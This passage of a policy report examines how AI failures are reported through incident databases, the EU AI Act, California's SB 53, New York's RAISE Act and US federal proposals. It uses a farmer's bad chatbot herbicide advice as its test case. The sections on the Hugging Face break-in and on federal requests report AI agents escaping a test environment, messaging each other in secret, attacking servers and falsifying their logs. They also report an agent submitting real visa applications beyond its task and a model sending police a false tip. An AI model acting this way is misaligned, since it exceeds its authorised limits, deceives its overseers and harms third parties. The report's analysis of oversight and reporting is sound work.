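The Act has some exceptions. A judge may allow the material into a criminal trial after examining it in private, if it contains evidence of a crime and the evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital can share the material more widely if every health-care provider identified in it agrees, or after removing details that identify patients, staff and institutions. It can also give information about an FDA-regulated product, such as an AI-enabled heart monitor, to the FDA or to a company that must report to the FDA. But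 many tools that summarise notes are not regulated as medical devices, so the hospital would need another exception to send the same account to the developer.

In 2019 the health department's inspector general published an evaluation based partly on a survey of hospitals. More than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. About 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future events. These are the hospitals' opinions, and they do not show that fewer patients were harmed. The evaluation also found that a planned national database had developed slowly, partly because organisations recorded events in different formats.

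Little public evidence exists on how often hospitals report AI failures through this route. ECRI, a non-profit that runs one of the patient safety organisations, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, but the list reflects its experts' judgement rather than a count of reports. The privilege that encourages hospitals to share these cases also prevents outsiders from searching the reports to see how many involve chatbots.

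Patients have challenged this secrecy in court. In 2004 Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". A hospital later argued that the federal Act allowed it to withhold such records because it had placed them in its patient safety system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court rejected the argument because state law already required the hospital to keep those records. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a report is privileged just because it sent a copy to a patient safety organisation.

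### Can one system serve learning and accountability?

Because learning and accountability call for conflicting designs, Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. The accountability system would often have to make reporting mandatory, since few companies would volunteer evidence against themselves.

They also see an advantage in keeping voluntary reports away from regulators, who may not want to hear about problems that reflect badly on them. Before the collision in Washington, for example, the FAA had designed the helicopter route and ran the control tower, so a report about either was partly a complaint about the FAA.

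Compulsory reporting can reduce harm when its terms are clear. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

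Pennsylvania comes close to combining the two goals. A 2002 state law requires hospitals to report events that harm patients and events that could have harmed them, all through the same online system. Reports of serious harm go to the state health department, which licenses hospitals, and to the Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency that studies the reports. Reports of near misses go only to the Authority. The hospital must also tell the patient in writing about a serious event.

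Pennsylvania's example suggests that one form can serve both learning and accountability, as long as the regulator doesn't see everything. A single form is simpler for a busy nurse than two systems. One weakness is that the hospital decides whether an event was serious, and it has a reason to choose the category the health department won't see.

The two goals also depend on each other in aviation. A pilot values the FAA's waiver only because the FAA can suspend licences. If it stopped enforcing its rules, pilots would lose one of their main reasons to send reports to NASA.

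### Bird strikes: when nobody is to blame

The FAA itself also runs a successful voluntary system, with the US Department of Agriculture, for reporting aircraft collisions with birds and other animals. The FAA's role as regulator probably matters less here because a pilot who hits an animal has seldom done anything wrong.

Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer, which estimated that people reported 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft. That is far higher than any of the reporting rates for dicamba damage, but it does not apply to all aviation. According to Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), the same study put the overall rate at 47% for 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. Both figures could be right if reporting was much worse for private aircraft, or if the 91% figure covers a narrower group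 of strikes.

Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting compulsory because it already received enough reports to follow national trends (summarised in AIN, 2015). A system can therefore be useful even if it misses half of all events, as long as the share it misses stays roughly constant or analysts can tell when it changes.

The bird-strike data allow such a check, because the FAA knows how many flights there are and which strikes caused damage. FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) shows that reported strikes at airports certified for passenger service rose from 12.7 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2000 to 41.3 in 2024. The rate of strikes that caused damage barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. Over the same period, the average weight of the reported birds fell from 0.76 to 0.27 kilograms. The most likely explanation is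 that people began reporting strikes by small birds that they would once have ignored. Counts of AI failures would be easier to interpret if serious cases were also counted separately.

Airport operations staff filed 63% of these reports in 2024, some of them after finding a dead bird. Pilots filed only 18%, and air traffic controllers filed 10%.

In Dolbeer's study, reports from the FAA's air traffic staff made up 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. Advisers who report AI failures could likewise add to what the developer has already heard from the client. For example, a farmer might complain to the developer about a chatbot's advice, and the extension agent could add what happened to the crop.

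Most people who report bird strikes do so voluntarily, but since 2012 the FAA has required its air traffic staff to report every strike they learn about. An advisory network could likewise make reporting part of its advisers' jobs and leave their clients free to decide whether to take part.

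## Public AI incident databases: what they collect and what they miss

Three large public databases record AI failures, but there is no official count like the FAA's for bird strikes. Most of the databases' entries come from the news, so failures that no journalist has covered rarely appear in them.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates from late 2018. Sean McGregor, who founded it and runs the organisation behind it, the Responsible AI Collaborative, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has its own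 database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).

The AIID and AIM counts in the table come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote. The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed, so the full total may be higher.

| Database | Where entries come from | Who decides what gets in | Entries |
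|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone can submit a published source | Human editors | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC | Anyone can submit an incident or controversy | Human reviewers | At least 1,478 |
| AIM | Software searches a news feed | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

AIM is larger because it is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They keep between 10 and 30 (the OECD's page gives both figures). Another model summarizes each one and fills in details such as country and severity. The OECD does not check the facts independently.

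The databases also differ in how they group articles about the same event. AIID's editors attach them all to one record, including articles about a later lawsuit. If the same system harms somebody else in much the same way, they record that as a separate incident, called a variant. AIM's software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing summaries and uses a model to determine whether they match. But it collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles may become separate incidents.

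Duplicates and general articles can inflate AIM's counts considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three distinct cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Software could also help with AIID's manual matching. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested models that rank existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, so that an editor could start with the most likely matches.

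### One entry, from submission to publication

In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed Incident 1695, an error by an AI medical scribe, which is software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. An Australian patient had agreed to let the software transcribe her first visit to a urologist. It wrote in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms, which was false. The Australian broadcaster ABC published her story on 14 August, and the front page dates the report 18 September.

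*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how submissions are handled. The submitter enters the story's web address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor looks for an existing record of the event, then asks whether there was harm or near harm and whether it would probably have happened without the AI system. The scribe's error passes this test because a human typist is unlikely to have invented the mushrooms.

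The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and chooses an incident date. Four more fields cover the developer, the deployer, whoever was harmed and the systems involved. In the title of Incident 1695, the editor wrote that the scribe "reportedly" added the claim, because the database's editors record allegations and do not rule on them.

An engineer at the company that makes the scribe could not find the fault from these fields. The engineer would need the recording or transcript to tell whether the software misheard a word or heard correctly but summarized it wrongly. Knowing the software's version and whether the urologist read the note before saving it would also help. The form has no separate fields for these facts. The company might still have the recording, but it would need the clinic and appointment time to find it.

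The other databases have similar gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which introduces a newer database for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), points out that neither AIAAIC nor AIM explicitly records how a system failed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared AIID with AIAAIC and found that they share only six fields and that an incident's severity is hard to judge from either. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now uses a language model to rate the severity of AIID's incidents, but the model works from the same reports and cannot supply facts that the journalist left out.

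### What press coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages at which an incident can drop out before it reaches a database. For example, if a farmer's pigweeds survive because a chatbot recommended the wrong herbicide, the farmer must notice the damage, blame the chatbot rather than the weather, keep a record of the answer, and tell somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If, hypothetically, half of the incidents reaching each stage got through it, only one in 64 would reach the database.

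The databases also miss some kinds of incident more than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral and prompt a company statement. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. In their example, nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Incidents with a police or court record are more likely to be recorded. On 21 September 2026, four of the five incidents at the top of AIID's front page concerned crimes or alleged crimes, and the fifth was the medical scribe.

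Recorded incidents are unevenly distributed across countries and sectors. In May 2024 the United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene. The largest sector was media, entertainment, sports and the arts, with 21%, and agriculture was not in the top seven. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that AIID's sources are almost all in English, although AIID's contributors sometimes use translation software to find sources in other languages.

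Large companies also appear often. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company that files reports with the US financial regulator, except Alphabet. These companies have so many users that they would have many incidents even if reporting were perfect. But according to the study, reliance on the media also over-represents large, English-speaking companies. The same mistake by a small firm's crop-advice app would get much less attention.

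The databases also capture slow harm poorly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases and found that gradual problems such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. None of the entries contained a child's own account, because every entry came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Advisers hear from the affected person directly, so first-hand accounts are one of the main things they could add.

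### Counts follow attention

A rise in database entries may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are more interested in it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A "harmful response" here is one that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
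|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew, but someone who looked only at AIID would conclude that chatbots had become much worse. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Even so, AIID has only 12 incidents against an estimated four million harmful responses, so researchers can learn little from it about how often chatbots cause harm.

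Attention can also fall as a technology becomes familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID in an index for insurers, predicts that routine failures will attract less coverage over time and suggests that under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater public interest. The OECD calls AIM a "media discourse monitor", a description that fits all three databases. It adds that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about new products and investment.

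Even the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to its importance. One of AIID's most active contributors told Richards and colleagues that the search for more articles stopped when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

### What happened after publication

AIID's founders hoped that developers would learn from its entries, and since 2023 its editors have tagged companies' public responses. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found tagged responses to only 48. Most of the 163 tagged reports were reactions from other people, such as parents and legislators, or company comments given when a journalist or regulator asked. Only five were official responses from a developer or deployer that met the database's own definition. In those five, the companies said they intended to improve, but not what they had learned or would do differently.

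The companies may have fixed some faults without announcing it, so these figures don't show that publication had no effect. But an adviser who submits a case to AIID should not expect an answer from the developer.

### Why companies and governments hold back

McGregor expected companies and governments to collect incidents too and share them with one another. In June 2026, nearly eight years after starting the database, McGregor wrote that this had not happened the way its founders hoped.

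Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them records of harm, mainly because of the risk of lawsuits. Somebody who sues over a defective product must show harm, and a company's own account of what its AI did wrong could be excellent evidence. Courts can order companies to hand over such records in discovery. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending.

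Governments have long collected reports of security flaws in software, and companies broadly accept this practice as useful to everyone. But powerful companies are likely to resist government collection of reports of harm from AI, because it may increase their liability.

McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Governments, in McGregor's view, should start with security incidents, label them as such, and broaden the collection later. McGregor also welcomes H.R. 9333, a then-new bill in the US Congress that would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting.

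These are realistic first steps, but they would do little for local advisers. If a company's lawyers keep the incident records private, an extension agent cannot learn whether other farmers received the same bad herbicide advice. Such advice is also not a security incident, so it would have to wait for the later stage. A legal privilege like the one for American hospitals' safety reports might make companies more willing to share, but it would also keep the records from the public.

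In September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later that month, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and others had had at least tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies evidently know of far more incidents than they publish.

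This gap is the best argument for making public reporting compulsory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed data on their own systems, whereas public databases mostly hold high-level information. As long as the data stay inside the company, outsiders can't analyse the causes or hold anyone accountable. Agarwal and Nene add that voluntary reporting without a reward depends on the reporter's motivation, and they recommend sector-specific laws that require or encourage reporting. A legal duty would also answer part of McGregor's objection, since companies that reported honestly would no longer take a risk that their competitors could avoid.

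A mandatory reporting law would not remove the fear of lawsuits, and a company that must report every harm it knows about has a reason not to look too hard for harms. The law also cannot recover information that nobody kept. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system's logs may be incomplete or lost and that customers may have altered the system. Reports from other sources could fill some of these gaps. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting to record, analyse and respond to incidents systematically. Advisers could contribute voluntary and citizen reports, which regulators could compare with the companies' own.

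### What an advisory network would need

None of the three databases seems to let an organisation send a batch of cases or file a case confidentially. AIID takes reports one at a time and publishes them, though people can submit anonymously. AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* asks for a real name and an email address and promises "strict confidence". This presumably protects the person who reports, since the incident is meant for a public repository. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit incidents to AIM.

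An adviser's first-hand account would also need a published source. The newer registry, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, asks submitters for a source that staff can retrieve, and staff set aside anything they cannot verify. A network could meet this requirement by publishing its own bulletin of cases and submitting that. AIID already accepts some sources other than news articles, such as academic papers and legal filings.

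The bulletin would have to describe specific events. Under AIID's rules, a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue" rather than an incident, so GROW's test of four chatbots would probably not qualify. If a farmer relied on a wrong answer, bought the wrong herbicide and was about to spray it when the county agent intervened, the case probably would qualify, because AIID counts a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm. The network would have to write up such cases carefully, because in a small county the crop, the date and the herbicide could identify the farmer even without a name.

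To take reports directly from advisers, a database would need a bulk upload, private fields for details that could identify a client, and a way to count repeated failures without publishing each one as a separate entry. It would also need staff to contact developers and tell advisers what came of their reports. CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, a guide from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists adequate resources and clearly assigned roles among the requirements for such a collection.

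By May 2024, only two named people had submitted more than 49 of AIID's incidents. A network of 500 advisers who each sent two cases a year would submit 1,000 a year, about two-thirds of all the incidents AIID held when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. AIID's editors would need more money and help, and anyone reading the totals would need to know that the sudden rise in reported AI failures on farms came from a new source of reports.

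## Where an AI report can go: regulators and developers

A public database can record an AI failure, but only the developer can fix the system, and only a regulator can compel the developer to do so. The European Union and several American states now have laws on reporting AI incidents. Most of these laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government and offer little to a farmer or shop owner with a complaint.

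An ordinary failure can serve as a test of each route. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot whether metribuzin will control pigweeds that resist atrazine, and gets the same confident yes that DeepSeek's chatbot gave in GROW's test. The farmer sprays, but the pigweeds survive. The farmer loses $40,000 worth of soybeans, but nobody is hurt.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues set out what counts as a serious incident and how long the developer has to report it:

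| What the AI system led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| A breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the developer never hears of the incident, the period never starts. Article 26 of the Act is meant to prevent this. It requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. For example, if a shop found that its hiring software was rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, it would have to tell the software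 company first.

Most of these duties have little effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The delay was meant to allow time to prepare technical standards and guidelines. Article 73 had its own starting date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably won't matter much until the other high-risk rules apply.

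Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73, with a standard reporting form, in September 2025. A&O Shearman's summary of the draft includes an example close to a small firm's experience. Banks already report major computer failures under another EU law, so they would file a separate AI Act report only if the incident involved fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would.

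Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind the best-known chatbots, have a different duty. Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a separate form for these reports. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

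Article 85 of the Act also lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline and does not require the authority to answer the complainant.

A European farmer whose soybeans died would get little help from these rules. Farm advice is not on the Act's high-risk list, and a wrong answer about weeds does not in itself break the Act. Article 55 is more promising because serious harm to property can count as a serious incident. But it is unclear whether one farm's loss is serious enough, and someone would first have to tell the model's developer about it.

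### California and New York

California's law covers far fewer kinds of harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
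- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Bad herbicide advice is none of these, so it would fall outside the definition even if thousands of farmers followed it and lost $2 billion.

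Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. The law requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An outsider could rarely answer the last question. The law does not require the form to ask for the model's name or output.

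The office also has to review reports from developers ("shall") but can choose whether to review those from the public ("may"). From 1 January 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary every year, but only of incidents it has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, as the full section on Counsel Stack shows. The public might therefore never learn of a report that the office chose not to review.

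Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the law ignores disinformation, discrimination, and AI that governments use to score people, who can lose public services as a result. Clients are more likely to come to an adviser about a refused benefit than about stolen model weights.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will add a second state portal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be in charge of it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The public will also be able to report there, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for the form.

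New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. However, Hochul counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly could therefore take much longer than three days to report. New York also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadline applies to the same rare events. An Illinois law with essentially the same definition and a 72-hour deadline also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

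### The Hugging Face break-in

The first major test of these definitions came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents when some of them used a software flaw to reach the internet. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

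At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Most of the definition clearly does not fit. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The clause on deception is closer, because it requires no harm and the agents had falsified their logs. But the clause excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive their developer, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor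 Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, since it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

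Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI and from outside researchers it chose to admit. The researchers could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed its causes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. By the end of November, Fischer and Presta had found no AI breakout that clearly met the state laws' definition.

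### Federal requests and bills

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such events, but the White House began asking for reports in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. After Anthropic disclosed this, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

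A day later, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) joined the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency, in publishing voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, but the metribuzin answer does not, because a chatbot that gives wrong advice is still under its operator's control. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for reporting both kinds of event to the three agencies.

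Several bills in Congress would go further:

- The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give developers of designated models seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Reportable events include attempts to evade human oversight and some near misses that only luck prevented from becoming worse. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, but a court could still hold the developer liable on the basis of other evidence.
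- The *FRONTIER Act* would create federal oversight of the most advanced models and override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. It was still in committee in September.
- H.R. 9333 would set up voluntary reporting of AI "flaws" through NIST.

The last of these, officially the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), suits local advisers best. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced it in June. Ross's revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have caused harm. The developer of a farm chatbot presumably has at least an implicit policy against recommending herbicides that won't work, so the metribuzin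 answer would probably qualify even if the county agent had stopped the spraying.

The revised text would also create a national database, which a university could run. Many American extension agents work for universities, so one of their employers could in principle host it. The text lists industry, academia, non-profits, civil society groups and public bodies as parties that might share information. An extension service fits that list more easily than an individual farmer.

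The bill sets no deadline for a reply and does not require developers to fix reported flaws. NIST would first have to bring together experts to agree on definitions, and it would have three years to report to Congress on the programme. Even if Congress passed the bill soon, advisers might wait years for a working database.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), an older proposal, was more explicitly open to everyone. It called for a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, where companies, researchers and the public could report AI incidents and hazards. It suggested a form that allows as much detail as possible but requires as little as possible. Such a form could bring in as many unusable reports as the first TreeAlert app did, so the hub would need staff to follow up on missing details. Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost roughly $10–25 million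 a year.

### Which routes would take the farmer's report

| Route | Who can report | Deadline for developers | Would it take the metribuzin case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No undue delay | Perhaps, if the loss is serious enough |
| EU, Article 85 complaint | Anyone | None | Only if somebody broke the Act |
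| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers and the public | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers and the public | 72 hours | No |
| US federal guidance | Developers | None (voluntary) | No |
| H.R. 9333, if it passes | Probably any organisation | None (voluntary) | Probably |

If the chatbot had instead told the farmer to mix two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas, and the farmer had died, this could be a serious incident under Article 55 in Europe. In California it would probably still not qualify, because a single death counts only if it results from theft or alteration of the model's weights or from loss of control of the model.

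Other laws may help when the AI laws do not. A faulty AI glucose monitor should be reported to the FDA, whatever the AI laws require. If the farmer's herbicide drifts and injures a neighbour's crop, the state agriculture department will investigate the spraying, although it has no particular reason to ask who recommended it. An adviser should therefore start with the regulator of the product or activity and ask it to record that AI was involved.

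### What developers do with reports

For most everyday failures, the developer is the only recipient that both accepts the report and can act on it. SB 53 helps a little by requiring the developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a way for ordinary people to contact it, but the law does not require the developer to reply.

A feedback button is the quickest way to report, if the farmer can find it. A support desk is better for reporting a loss, because the farmer can describe what happened in the field and ask for a reference number. Programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws mostly cover security holes and ways around a model's safeguards, so a factual error about weeds may not qualify. Few people know about these channels, so a network should probably keep its own list of addresses instead of leaving each adviser to search.

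Little of the evidence on how developers respond concerns ordinary users. Official company responses are very rare in the AI Incident Database. Cases from 2026 also show that developers can take a month or more to contact people their systems have affected. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but according to Hoefer the company did not detect this until late September.

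These delays suggest that some developers have trouble finding serious failures in their own records and would have benefited from an early call from outside. If the Philadelphia police had known whom to call in July, Anthropic might have found the problem two months sooner. The delays do not show how quickly a support desk answers a farmer.

Software security partly solves this problem with outside coordinators. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, takes reports of security flaws, contacts the affected companies and normally publishes the flaws after 45 days, whether or not the companies have a fix. This gives companies time to respond and a reason not to ignore the report. A coordinator for AI could also test whether other developers' chatbots make the same mistake about metribuzin and contact all those developers at once, which a single farmer is unlikely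 to do. But the deadline might need to vary, because retraining a model can be harder than patching a program, and a dangerous answer may need a warning within days.

### When the seller did not build the model

The farmer may have used an app from a farm-supply company rather than the model developer's own chatbot. The wrong answer could then have come from the model, from the company's instructions to it, or from an outdated herbicide label in the company's files.

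The report should usually go first to the company that sells the app. That company knows which model and version the app was using, may have a record of the conversation, and can correct its files or switch off the feature itself. It also has a contract with the model's developer, so it is more likely than the farmer to get an answer. The EU AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems, where the deployer informs the developer of the system it uses. If the seller then finds that the general-purpose model is at fault, it can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 that the model's developer has broken the rules.

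The seller may not pass the report on, though. It may fear losing customers, and SB 53 does not require it to report, because that duty falls on companies that train frontier models. An adviser should send a copy to the model's developer if somebody could get hurt, if the seller does not answer, or if the model seems to be at fault. As a rough check, the adviser can put the question several times to the developer's own chatbot. The model is the more likely cause if the chatbot also recommends metribuzin; otherwise the app is, although it may be running an older version of the model. The adviser should tell both companies about the other report so that the same lost crop is not counted twice.

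Sometimes the model's developer cannot help. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, change it and run it on their own computers, so its original developer may never see the conversations. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain. In the farmer's case, only the company that sells the app could correct it. A report could still help the original developer avoid the same mistake in the next version of the model.

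Moran's bill deals with part of this problem. It would treat a company that modifies a model as the developer if the changes bring the model up to the government's risk threshold. A farm-supply company that only adds herbicide labels to a chatbot would fall far short of that threshold.

### Should the laws cover more?

Matias and Zhang mainly criticize the RAISE Act for relying on how much computing power went into a model. A smaller model can also do damage if people give it enough freedom. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. A small model that sets the dose on a crop sprayer would then get more attention than a much larger one that writes poems.

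They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. Both ideas would matter to advisers, who have little spare time and might have to report on a product their own employer supplies.

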